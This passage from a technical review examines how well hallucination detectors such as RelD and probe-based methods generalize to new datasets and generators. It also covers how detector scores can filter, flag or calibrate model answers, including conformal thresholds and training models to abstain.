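- They removed one generator's answers and compared the result with training on equally many answers from all six. The average AUC changed by only 0.002 to 0.004, in favor of leaving the generator out. But RAGTruth gave every prompt to all six generators, so the training data still contained other answers to the test prompts.
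- They removed those prompts too. The AUC fell by 0.003 on average, and the change for single generators ranged from −0.018 to +0.013.
- They measured separately how much the altered mix of training answers mattered, and found an effect of 0.001.

Among these six generators, all from 2023, switching to one not seen in training therefore lowers AUC by at most about 0.02. The tests cover only the probe, not the higher-scoring combination.

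### Why the results differ

| Test | What was new | Source text in the input | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelD, eight training datasets | Dataset | At most 128 tokens in all | 0.87 to 0.74 |
| SAPLMA, RAGTruth to SQuAD | Dataset | Yes | 0.75 to 0.55 |
| Entity probe, HealthBench | Dataset | No | None |
| Entity probes, other generators | Generator | No | Typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower |
| Grounding Probes, one generator left out | Generator | Yes | At most about 0.02 |
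| Grounding Probes, HaluEval summaries | Dataset and generator | Yes | 0.77–0.84 to 0.64–0.70 |

A new generator changes less than a new dataset does. In the tests that left out one generator, the tasks, the prompt style and the rule for labeling errors stayed the same, and only the wording and frequency of the errors varied. A new dataset can change all of these at once. RelD reads only text, so it may well also handle a new generator more easily than a new dataset, but nobody has reported testing this.

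Including the source in the input makes it possible to check an answer about an unfamiliar subject, but it doesn't guarantee good performance on a new dataset. SAPLMA failed on SQuAD despite having the source text, and Grounding Probes lost 0.10 to 0.17 on HaluEval's summaries. They did well on HaluEval's questions, with AUCs of 0.837 to 0.943, but the errors there were written deliberately and are unusually easy to detect. A source isn't always necessary. The entity probes work without one because they can use what a model with billions of parameters has learned about the world. RelD has a much smaller network, and its input includes only a fragment of most sources, so it has little knowledge or evidence to use when the dataset is new.

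Labels also explain some of the difference. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on question-answering data labeled by word overlap with a reference, which is similar to part of RelD's method. These probes had AUCs of 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for probes trained on human labels, even though most of the overlap-trained probes were trained on 28 times as many examples. The overlap-trained probes also had no source texts and differed in several technical settings. After the researchers adjusted for the largest of these differences, the gap was still 0.08 to 0.21. More data of RelD's kind would therefore be a poor substitute for a smaller set labeled by the standard the discriminator has to apply.

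The amount of suitable data also matters. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 methods on RAGTruth and found AUCs of only 0.43 to 0.57, even for detectors trained on other RAGTruth answers. They used 500 answers, 400 of them for training, and one of their probes had 49,164 inputs. A probe with so many inputs and so few examples can fit its training data without learning anything general. Rathmayr and colleagues saw this even with 15,090 answers. Before they limited the probe's flexibility, one version had an AUC of 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801 on new answers.

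There is much less evidence on new kinds of error. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that different detectors suit different kinds of error. If a generator lacks a fact, its answers tend to vary, so a measure of uncertainty can help detect the error. Checking answers against a reference text works well when one is available. A discriminator trained on one kind of error may therefore miss another, even with the same dataset and generator.

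### What RelD's own errors suggest

Chen and colleagues grouped RelD's classifications by the four possible outcomes but not by type of hallucination, so their analysis can't show which types it catches. The analysis does contain some hints about what the network relies on.

In the moon-landing example, RelD rejected the correct answer, "Apollo 11". The reference was also "Apollo 11", so a misleading overlap label probably doesn't explain the error. The question reads like one from TriviaQA, where the final tags are split 53 to 47, so recognizing the dataset would hardly have helped. RelD would need to have learned the fact or found it in the part of the context that fits in its input. A larger model would almost certainly have learned it.

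RelD's scores were most concentrated for wrong answers that it rejected. For right answers that it accepted, they were spread widely and had several peaks. The researchers take this as a sign of uncertainty. But each dataset may have its own typical score, which would also produce several peaks when the datasets are pooled. Plotting the scores for each dataset separately would show whether this is the cause.

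They also compared the words in correctly and incorrectly judged examples. RelD did better on content related to "story" and worse on content related to "country". They caution that vocabulary alone may not explain the difference. The words could also reflect which dataset an example came from, since stories are common in some of RelQA's sources and rare in others.

### Testing on the models of late 2026

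RelD's generators date from 2023 or earlier. *CHORD* includes newer ones, such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but all of them are open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Testing whether a discriminator works on the strongest current models would require fresh answers from those models, with naturally occurring errors. Ideally, the questions would also be newer than the training data of the model that reads the answers.

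Tests should separate the effect of new questions from the effect of a new generator. Researchers could give questions seen in training to a new generator, new questions to a generator seen in training, and new questions to a new generator, and grade all the answers by the same standard. They should run each version with and without a source text and, when there is one, give the discriminator the whole text.

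Performance on a new type of hallucination needs a separate test and is harder to isolate. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) covers five types but takes them from different datasets, so when the type changes, the dataset usually changes too. An answer labeled free of one type may still contain another. A cleaner test would label every answer for all the types, leave one type out of training, and measure how often the discriminator catches it.

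Detectors also need to be tested on more answers when the generator is better, because it makes fewer errors. GPT-4 hallucinated in 42 of its 450 RAGTruth test answers, and the 95% interval for the combined detector's AUC on those 450 answers ran from 0.81 to 0.93. If a current model made errors in 2% of its answers, researchers would have to grade about 10,000 answers to collect 200 errors.

The results should include a separate AUC for each dataset and generator, because a discriminator can raise its pooled AUC by recognizing where an answer came from. Rathmayr and colleagues' combined detector had an AUC of 0.924 when they pooled all six generators, but averaged 0.896 when they scored each generator separately. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with a naive rule based on features of the training data. For RelD, that rule could be based on just the dataset's name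 and the answer's length.

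## Filtering and flagging answers by their score

A program can use a discriminator's scores to withhold low-scoring answers, so that fewer errors reach the reader. This doesn't make the generator err less often, and some of the withheld answers are correct. Chen and colleagues mention mitigation only as future work and didn't test RelD as a filter.

### How much a filter helps

The benefit depends on how often the generator errs. The table follows 1,000 answers through a discriminator that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, when a program withholds everything flagged:

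| | 25% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers flagged | 200 | 40 |
| Right answers flagged | 150 | 190 |
| Wrong answers shown | 50 | 10 |
| Right answers shown | 600 | 760 |
| Error rate among shown answers | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 57% | 17% |

In both cases the reader sees far fewer errors. But with the better generator, the filter withholds 190 right answers to stop 40 wrong ones, so about five of every six flags are false alarms.

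A filter multiplies the odds of an error by a fixed factor equal to the share of wrong answers it passes divided by the share of right answers it passes. If it passes 20% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones, that factor is 1/4. When 25% of answers are wrong before filtering, the filter reduces errors from one for every 3 right answers to one for every 12, so one in 13 of the answers shown is wrong.

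The discriminator in this example is slightly better than most real ones. If its scores were normally distributed with the same variance for right and wrong answers, its AUC would be 0.88, above the typical range of 0.70 to 0.85. RelD also makes a different mix of errors from the discriminator in the example. By the rough estimate made earlier, it passes nearly every right answer and about a third of the unreliable ones. On RelQA, where 46% of answers are tagged "unreliable", a filter based on RelD would therefore withhold few good answers and lower the unreliable share to about 22% of the answers shown.

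### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, c_wrong the cost of showing a wrong answer, and c_withheld the cost of withholding a right one. Showing the answer costs (1 − p) × c_wrong on average, and withholding it costs p × c_withheld. Showing is cheaper when

p > c_wrong / (c_wrong + c_withheld).

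If showing a wrong drug dose does 19 times as much harm as withholding a correct one, the threshold for showing an answer is a 0.95 probability that it is right. In a film quiz where the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. RelD's threshold of 0.5 suits only the quiz, and only after calibration, because its raw output isn't a probability of being right.

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that leads to the same threshold. The test designer would instruct a model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. Putting these values into the formula above gives exactly t. A threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9 points. For 0.75 the penalty should be 3, although the paper prints 2. They want test designers to state t openly because the ideal penalty would be impractical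 to work out, since it would depend on the question, the application and its users.

Readers could also set the threshold themselves. In *HILL*, Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues (2024) showed nine people a mock-up of ChatGPT with a slider for the minimum confidence of a response, from 5% to 95%. Five of the nine counted it among their three favorite features, while others found it more of a toy. The researchers left the slider out of the working version because they weren't sure how to build it.

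The cost formula assumes that a flagged answer is lost. If a person instead checks the flagged answer and catches any error, the check costs the same amount r whether the answer is right or wrong. Checking is worthwhile when p, the probability that the answer is right, is below 1 − r / c_wrong. If a check costs $5 and an error costs $100, checking is worthwhile for every answer with p below 0.95.

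### How many right answers a filter loses

A risk–coverage curve shows the effect of every possible threshold. Coverage is the share of questions whose answer the reader still sees, and risk is the error rate among those answers. To draw the curve, one ranks the answers by score and adds them one at a time, starting with the highest. If the fifth, eighth and tenth of ten ranked answers are wrong, the risk is 0% at 40% coverage, 20% at 50%, 14% at 70% and 30% at 100%. The area under the curve summarizes the discriminator's performance over all thresholds, and a smaller area is better.

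In May 2026, Yona and colleagues estimated what share of right answers a filter must discard to reach a low error rate. They simulated a generator that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has well-calibrated confidence scores, then raised the threshold until only 5% of the shown answers were wrong. This discarded 52% of the right answers at an AUC of 0.71 and about 28% at an AUC of 0.85. The loss fell below 5% only at AUCs of 0.95 or more, which are higher than any they found reported for questions that depend on a model's knowledge.

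Even a perfect discriminator would have to withhold some answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a formula for the minimum, which for answers that are simply right or wrong is

(μ − α) / (1 − α),

where μ is the generator's error rate and α the target. Going from 25% to 5% therefore requires withholding at least 0.20 / 0.95, or 21%, of all answers. The last column below follows from the losses that Yona and colleagues report:

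| AUC | Right answers lost | All answers withheld |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (perfect) | 0% | 21% |
| 0.95 | Under 5% | Under 25% |
| 0.85 | About 28% | About 43% |
| 0.71 | 52% | 62% |

At an AUC of 0.71, about two thirds of the withholding is due to the discriminator's mistakes, and the rest would be necessary anyway.

These losses depend on the shape of the simulated scores as well as on the AUC. Yona and colleagues chose a shape that matched a published calibration chart. If the scores were instead normally distributed with equal variances, the same three AUCs would mean losing about 94%, 46% and 11% of the right answers. Two discriminators with the same AUC can thus lose very different shares of right answers at the strict thresholds a medical or financial application would use. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve instead of a single AUC. They also recommend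 comparing methods at the same error rate, since anyone can lower an existing method's error rate by making it refuse more often.

They find the same trade-off in the results of leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most of the models rarely refuse to answer and make many errors. Those with fewer errors refuse much more often and give fewer right answers. No model gives many right answers and few wrong ones. The refusals come from the models themselves, so these results don't show how well a separate discriminator would filter their answers.

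### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that gave a 5% error rate on past answers may do worse on new ones, especially if it was chosen because it looked best on a small sample. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that classical methods for choosing a threshold generally don't control the error rate among accepted answers without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Conformal and related methods avoid those assumptions by adding a safety margin.

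*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one version. It works on a set of graded answers that played no part in training:

1. For each candidate threshold, count the answers it would accept and the errors among them.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate, which is the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count.
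3. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this bound at or below the target.

Suppose the error rate among accepted answers should be at most 5%, with 95% confidence. A threshold that accepts 100 answers with 2 errors fails because the upper bound on its error rate is 6.2%. With 4 errors in 200 answers, the observed rate is still 2%, but the bound falls to 4.5% and the threshold passes. Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 59 accepted answers to pass.

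Trying many thresholds gives a bad one more chances to pass by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a threshold chosen this way as a separate statistical problem. One solution, called Learn then Test, makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests. Another is to choose the threshold on one set of answers and compute the bound on a second set, as Wagner did in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026). In one of his tests, the model was allowed to answer at most 15% of questions with a false premise. Qwen2.5-14B answered 8 of 77 (10%), but the upper bound was 18%, so the threshold failed. With so few examples, the bound can reject a good threshold, and on new questions this one's rate was only 6.6%.

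Guarantees also differ in which error rate they limit. The one in *Pause and Reflect* (2026) limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. In the first table, 50 wrong answers reach the reader out of 1,000 questions, which is 5% of all questions but 7.7% of the answers the reader sees. A system that never answers would have an error rate of zero, so meeting the guarantee doesn't show that a system is useful.

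All of these methods assume exchangeability, which roughly means that the graded answers and the new ones come from the same mixture in no particular order. The assumption fails when users start asking about new subjects or a company replaces the generator. A discriminator that does worse on unfamiliar datasets, as RelD does, would then pass more errors than the bound allows. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also sets its thresholds on held-out answers, but claims no guarantee for data that differ from them.

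Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses this about a related method, which makes an answer less specific until it is likely enough to be correct. An average error rate of 5% could include rates of 1% on geography and 20% on medicine. The guarantee also covers only what the graders counted as an error. If they graded by word overlap, a wrong answer that shared most of its words with the reference answer would count as right.

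### One threshold for two kinds of failure

Some questions, such as when Armstrong landed on Mars, have no right answer. A generator may still answer them with high confidence, so a score based on its confidence can't be relied on to filter out those answers. Wagner tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Classifiers trained on the models' token probabilities separated the two kinds of question with AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.67, while classifiers trained on their internal activations reached 0.97 to 0.99.

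Much of that difference comes from the dataset. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware use different vocabulary, and a classifier given only the words of the question already had an AUC of 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which contain a false assumption. There the activations gave AUCs of 0.69 to 0.73, and the token probabilities gave 0.50 to 0.58. Telling a model to check the premise of each question worked badly, because the model also disputed 57% of the sound premises.

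He then used two thresholds, one for whether the question has an answer and one for whether the given answer is right. With Llama-3.1-8B on SelfAware, this kept 75% of the right answers within the set limits, while a single confidence threshold kept 31%. Merging the two scores into one kept 81%, but no longer showed which risk had caused an answer to be withheld. The limit for wrong answers was a generous 50%, since the model got only 42% of the answerable questions right. The second score helped, but the filtered answers would still be far too unreliable for most uses.

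### Confident errors

No threshold can separate wrong answers from right ones that score equally high. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors. They started with questions that a model answered correctly in one standard run and all five random ones. Then they put harmless text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases in which the model now answered wrongly, even though it evidently knew the right answer.

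One study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Models tuned to follow instructions were more certain of their errors. About a fifth of the basic Mistral-7B's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while a fifth of the tuned version's had 0.9 or more. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

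These confident errors aren't random. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the child's request and a second text, a dialogue between two students, produced confident errors on some of the same questions. The overlap between the two sets of errors was 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

The range of 10% to 40% isn't an estimate for everyday use. Simhi and colleagues provoked the errors with altered prompts and left out every question that the model couldn't already answer reliably. They also excluded widespread misconceptions that a model has learned as fact, which are probably another large source of confident errors. They tested only the generator's own certainty, not a separate discriminator, which might catch some of these errors because it doesn't depend on how sure the generator was.

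Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, found a similar failure when two sources disagreed. Her filter withheld an answer if it had too little support, which she calculated as

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3,

with a cut-off of 0.55. A is the agreement among three answers to the same question, P is how little the answer changes when the question is rephrased, and C is the share of the answer's words that occur in the supplied text. For ten questions with contradictory sources, the correct response was to decline. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini usually picked one source and stuck to it, so all three signals looked good, and the filter let through seven of the ten answers.

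### What to do with a flagged answer

The simplest option is to withhold an answer that the discriminator scores as unreliable. In Hintsanen's full test of 50 questions, this filter reduced the share of questions that models answered when they should have declined from 30–50% to 18–24%, without blocking answers to any of the ten questions that had an answer in the text. Instructing the models to decline when the evidence was insufficient worked better overall, with rates of 0–6%, but made two of the three models refuse one of those ten questions. Combining the two methods gave rates of 0–4%.

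The filter did better than the instruction in a second test, with 100 questions and no supporting text. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined only 62 of them when instructed to, while the filter stopped all 100 answers. But any answer counted as a hallucination in this test, even a true one. Without a text, C is always 0, so S can't be lower than 0.33, and moderate disagreement among the samples is enough to block an answer. The test shows that the filter enforces a rule against answering without a source, but not that it can tell true answers from false ones.

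Flagging a doubtful answer instead of removing it lets the reader decide whether to trust it, without losing correct answers. HILL, a tool by Leiser and colleagues, prompts ChatGPT to check its own response, highlights doubtful passages and displays a confidence score. In a test on 128 questions from SQuAD 2.0, it flagged 24 of the 38 wrong responses and 28 of the 90 correct ones, so slightly more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Of the responses without a warning, 18% were wrong, compared with 30% of all responses.

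The confidence score was much less informative than the highlighting. It averaged 83.8 for correct responses and 82.4 for wrong ones. It was partly based on estimates of the response's political leaning and commercial interest, which have little to do with whether an answer is true. Yet several of the five interviewees considered the score the most important feature. One said they would recheck a response if its score was low, but with averages this close, the score would rarely have helped them decide when to do so.

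Any warning system carries a risk that people will take the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer is right. In a separate survey, 17 people agreed much more strongly that HILL's interface drew attention to possible hallucinations than that ChatGPT's did (6.7 against 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7). But they were also less critical of what HILL presented as fact (3.8 against 5.1), and HILL missed 14 of the 38 wrong responses in the test on SQuAD 2.0. The survey asked only for opinions, and the interviewees watched videos instead of using the tool, so the study doesn't show whether warnings help people make fewer mistakes.

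A program can also discard the flagged answer and draw another. This works well if the generator's errors vary between samples. If the generator answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and the program keeps sampling until an answer passes the discriminator from the first table, 86% of the answers it shows will be right. But if the generator always gets a question wrong, each new sample is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of five wrong answers passes is 67%, compared with 20% for a single answer. A program should therefore limit the number of attempts and show no answer if none passes.

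HalluCounter, the detector by Urlana and colleagues, compares all the sampled responses before choosing one. If it predicts that the generator can answer the question correctly, it picks the response with the highest weighted sum of two scores, giving 0.3 to how well the response follows from the question and 0.7 to how well the other responses support it. This rule can select an error that the generator repeats often. Detection worked about as well with three samples as with ten, so the method can use less computation. Experts approved of most of its choices, but their approval doesn't measure how many more questions it gets right than a program that keeps the first sample.

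Reviewers with limited time find more errors by checking flagged answers than by checking a random sample. Bouchard and Chauhan, of the healthcare company CVS Health, name filtering and targeted human review as the two uses of their scoring toolkit, uqlm, and argue that checking a random sample is unlikely to be enough in high-risk applications. When 5% of answers are wrong, a reviewer has to read an average of 20 random answers to find one error, but only about six flagged ones. False alarms also do less harm in human review than in a filter, because the reviewer can release the correct answers.

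A search can fill this role instead of a person. Yona and colleagues suggest that a model should search when its confidence is low and report any conflict between a source and what it had learned. They didn't test this proposal, but they cite several studies in which current search agents use their tools far too often because they can't judge which questions they could answer without them. A confident error would never trigger the search. Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't help with some mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, and that a model will still guess when a search finds nothing if its training rewarded guessing.

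### Expressing doubt instead of withholding

Yona and colleagues argue against treating every error as a hallucination, because filtering out every possible error also loses right answers. They reserve the word for confident errors, and want models to express doubt in proportion to their uncertainty. If a model gives 100 answers with a well-calibrated confidence of 60%, about 60 of them are right, and a strict filter would withhold them all. A model that introduced each answer with "I'm not certain, but" would still give the reader the right answers, along with a warning that any of the 100 could be wrong.

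They call this faithful uncertainty. A hedge is faithful if it reflects how likely the model would be to give a conflicting answer when asked again. This is an easier goal than separating truth from error, because it depends only on the model's state and not on facts the model may lack. Yona and colleagues accept that a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would state it confidently and still count as faithful. They call such cases "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. The errors that Simhi and colleagues collected would also remain, even though the model already had the knowledge in those cases.

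Yona and colleagues answer three objections:

- Work on expressing doubt could distract researchers from making models more knowledgeable. They reply that the two goals complement each other and that developers already have strong reasons to pursue the second.
- Users may prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging annoying. They reply that a model can mark a single date or line of code without hedging the whole response, and that their proposal doesn't apply to creative writing.
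- Better probes might find a reliable signal of truth inside the model, which would make filtering cheap. They think the search worthwhile but doubt that such a signal exists for every rare fact.

The reply about users is the least convincing, because it assumes that people notice the hedges, and a hedge doesn't protect readers who miss it. One of HILL's early mock-ups used phrases such as "To my knowledge" for uncertain sentences. Five of the nine participants complained that these weren't clearly marked, and two overlooked them. Participants ranked colored highlighting first among ways of marking doubt and hedged wording last, though nine people are too few to settle the matter.

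Current models also tend to sound confident even when their answers vary, and training them to hedge is difficult. Training examples are fixed while a model's knowledge changes during training, so an example that teaches "I don't know" may concern a fact the model has since learned. A model might also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, without assessing its own uncertainty. A discriminator avoids both problems because it adds the warning from outside the model. Its score can then represent the chance that the answer is right, which is what most readers want to know.

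### Training the generator to abstain

Filtering would be less necessary if generators declined to answer when they were likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that generators guess instead because of how developers test them. Ordinary grading gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

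*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, August 2026) compares two ways of training a model to abstain. The usual way grades the model's answers to the training questions, then trains it to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions it got wrong and to repeat its own answer to the others. The paper's alternative needs no grades. It ranks the training questions by the average log-probability of the model's answer and trains the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the lowest-ranked ones.

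They trained six small models and tested them on 700 trivia questions about people and things that didn't appear in the training questions. Another language model graded the answers. The error rates below count only the questions that a model answered, and coverage refers to the method without grades. The last column is an estimate that assumes the untrained models answered every question:

| Model | Errors, untrained | Errors, trained with grades | Errors, trained without grades | Coverage | Right answers lost |
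|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% | 63% |

The researchers found no detectable difference between the two methods on any model, which is useful because grades are expensive. They note that this doesn't prove the methods equal. They matched the second method's coverage to the first's only approximately and trained each model once.

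Both methods greatly lower the error rate, but mostly by refusing to answer. The best model still declined 62% of the questions. Asaria and colleagues report about seven useful refusals for every right answer lost, but the figures in the table imply a ratio of between 1.6 and 4, so the higher number probably comes from a looser threshold. Their figure of 36% for questions that received a wrong answer with a confidence too high to be caught must also come from a looser threshold, because wrong answers of any kind make up only 2% to 7% of all questions at the coverage shown here. Even so, confident errors were the main remaining failure, and the training reinforces them because it trains the model to repeat every answer it was confident about.

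Asaria and colleagues didn't compare training with applying a threshold to the same log-probabilities from the unchanged model, so their study doesn't show whether training works better than a filter. Training is more convenient because the finished model needs no second program to check it. With a filter, a hospital and a quiz app can use the same generator with different thresholds, and either can change its threshold without retraining anything. A filter can also use a discriminator with knowledge or sources that the generator lacks, while a model trained on its own confidence can learn to decline only the questions it was already unsure about.
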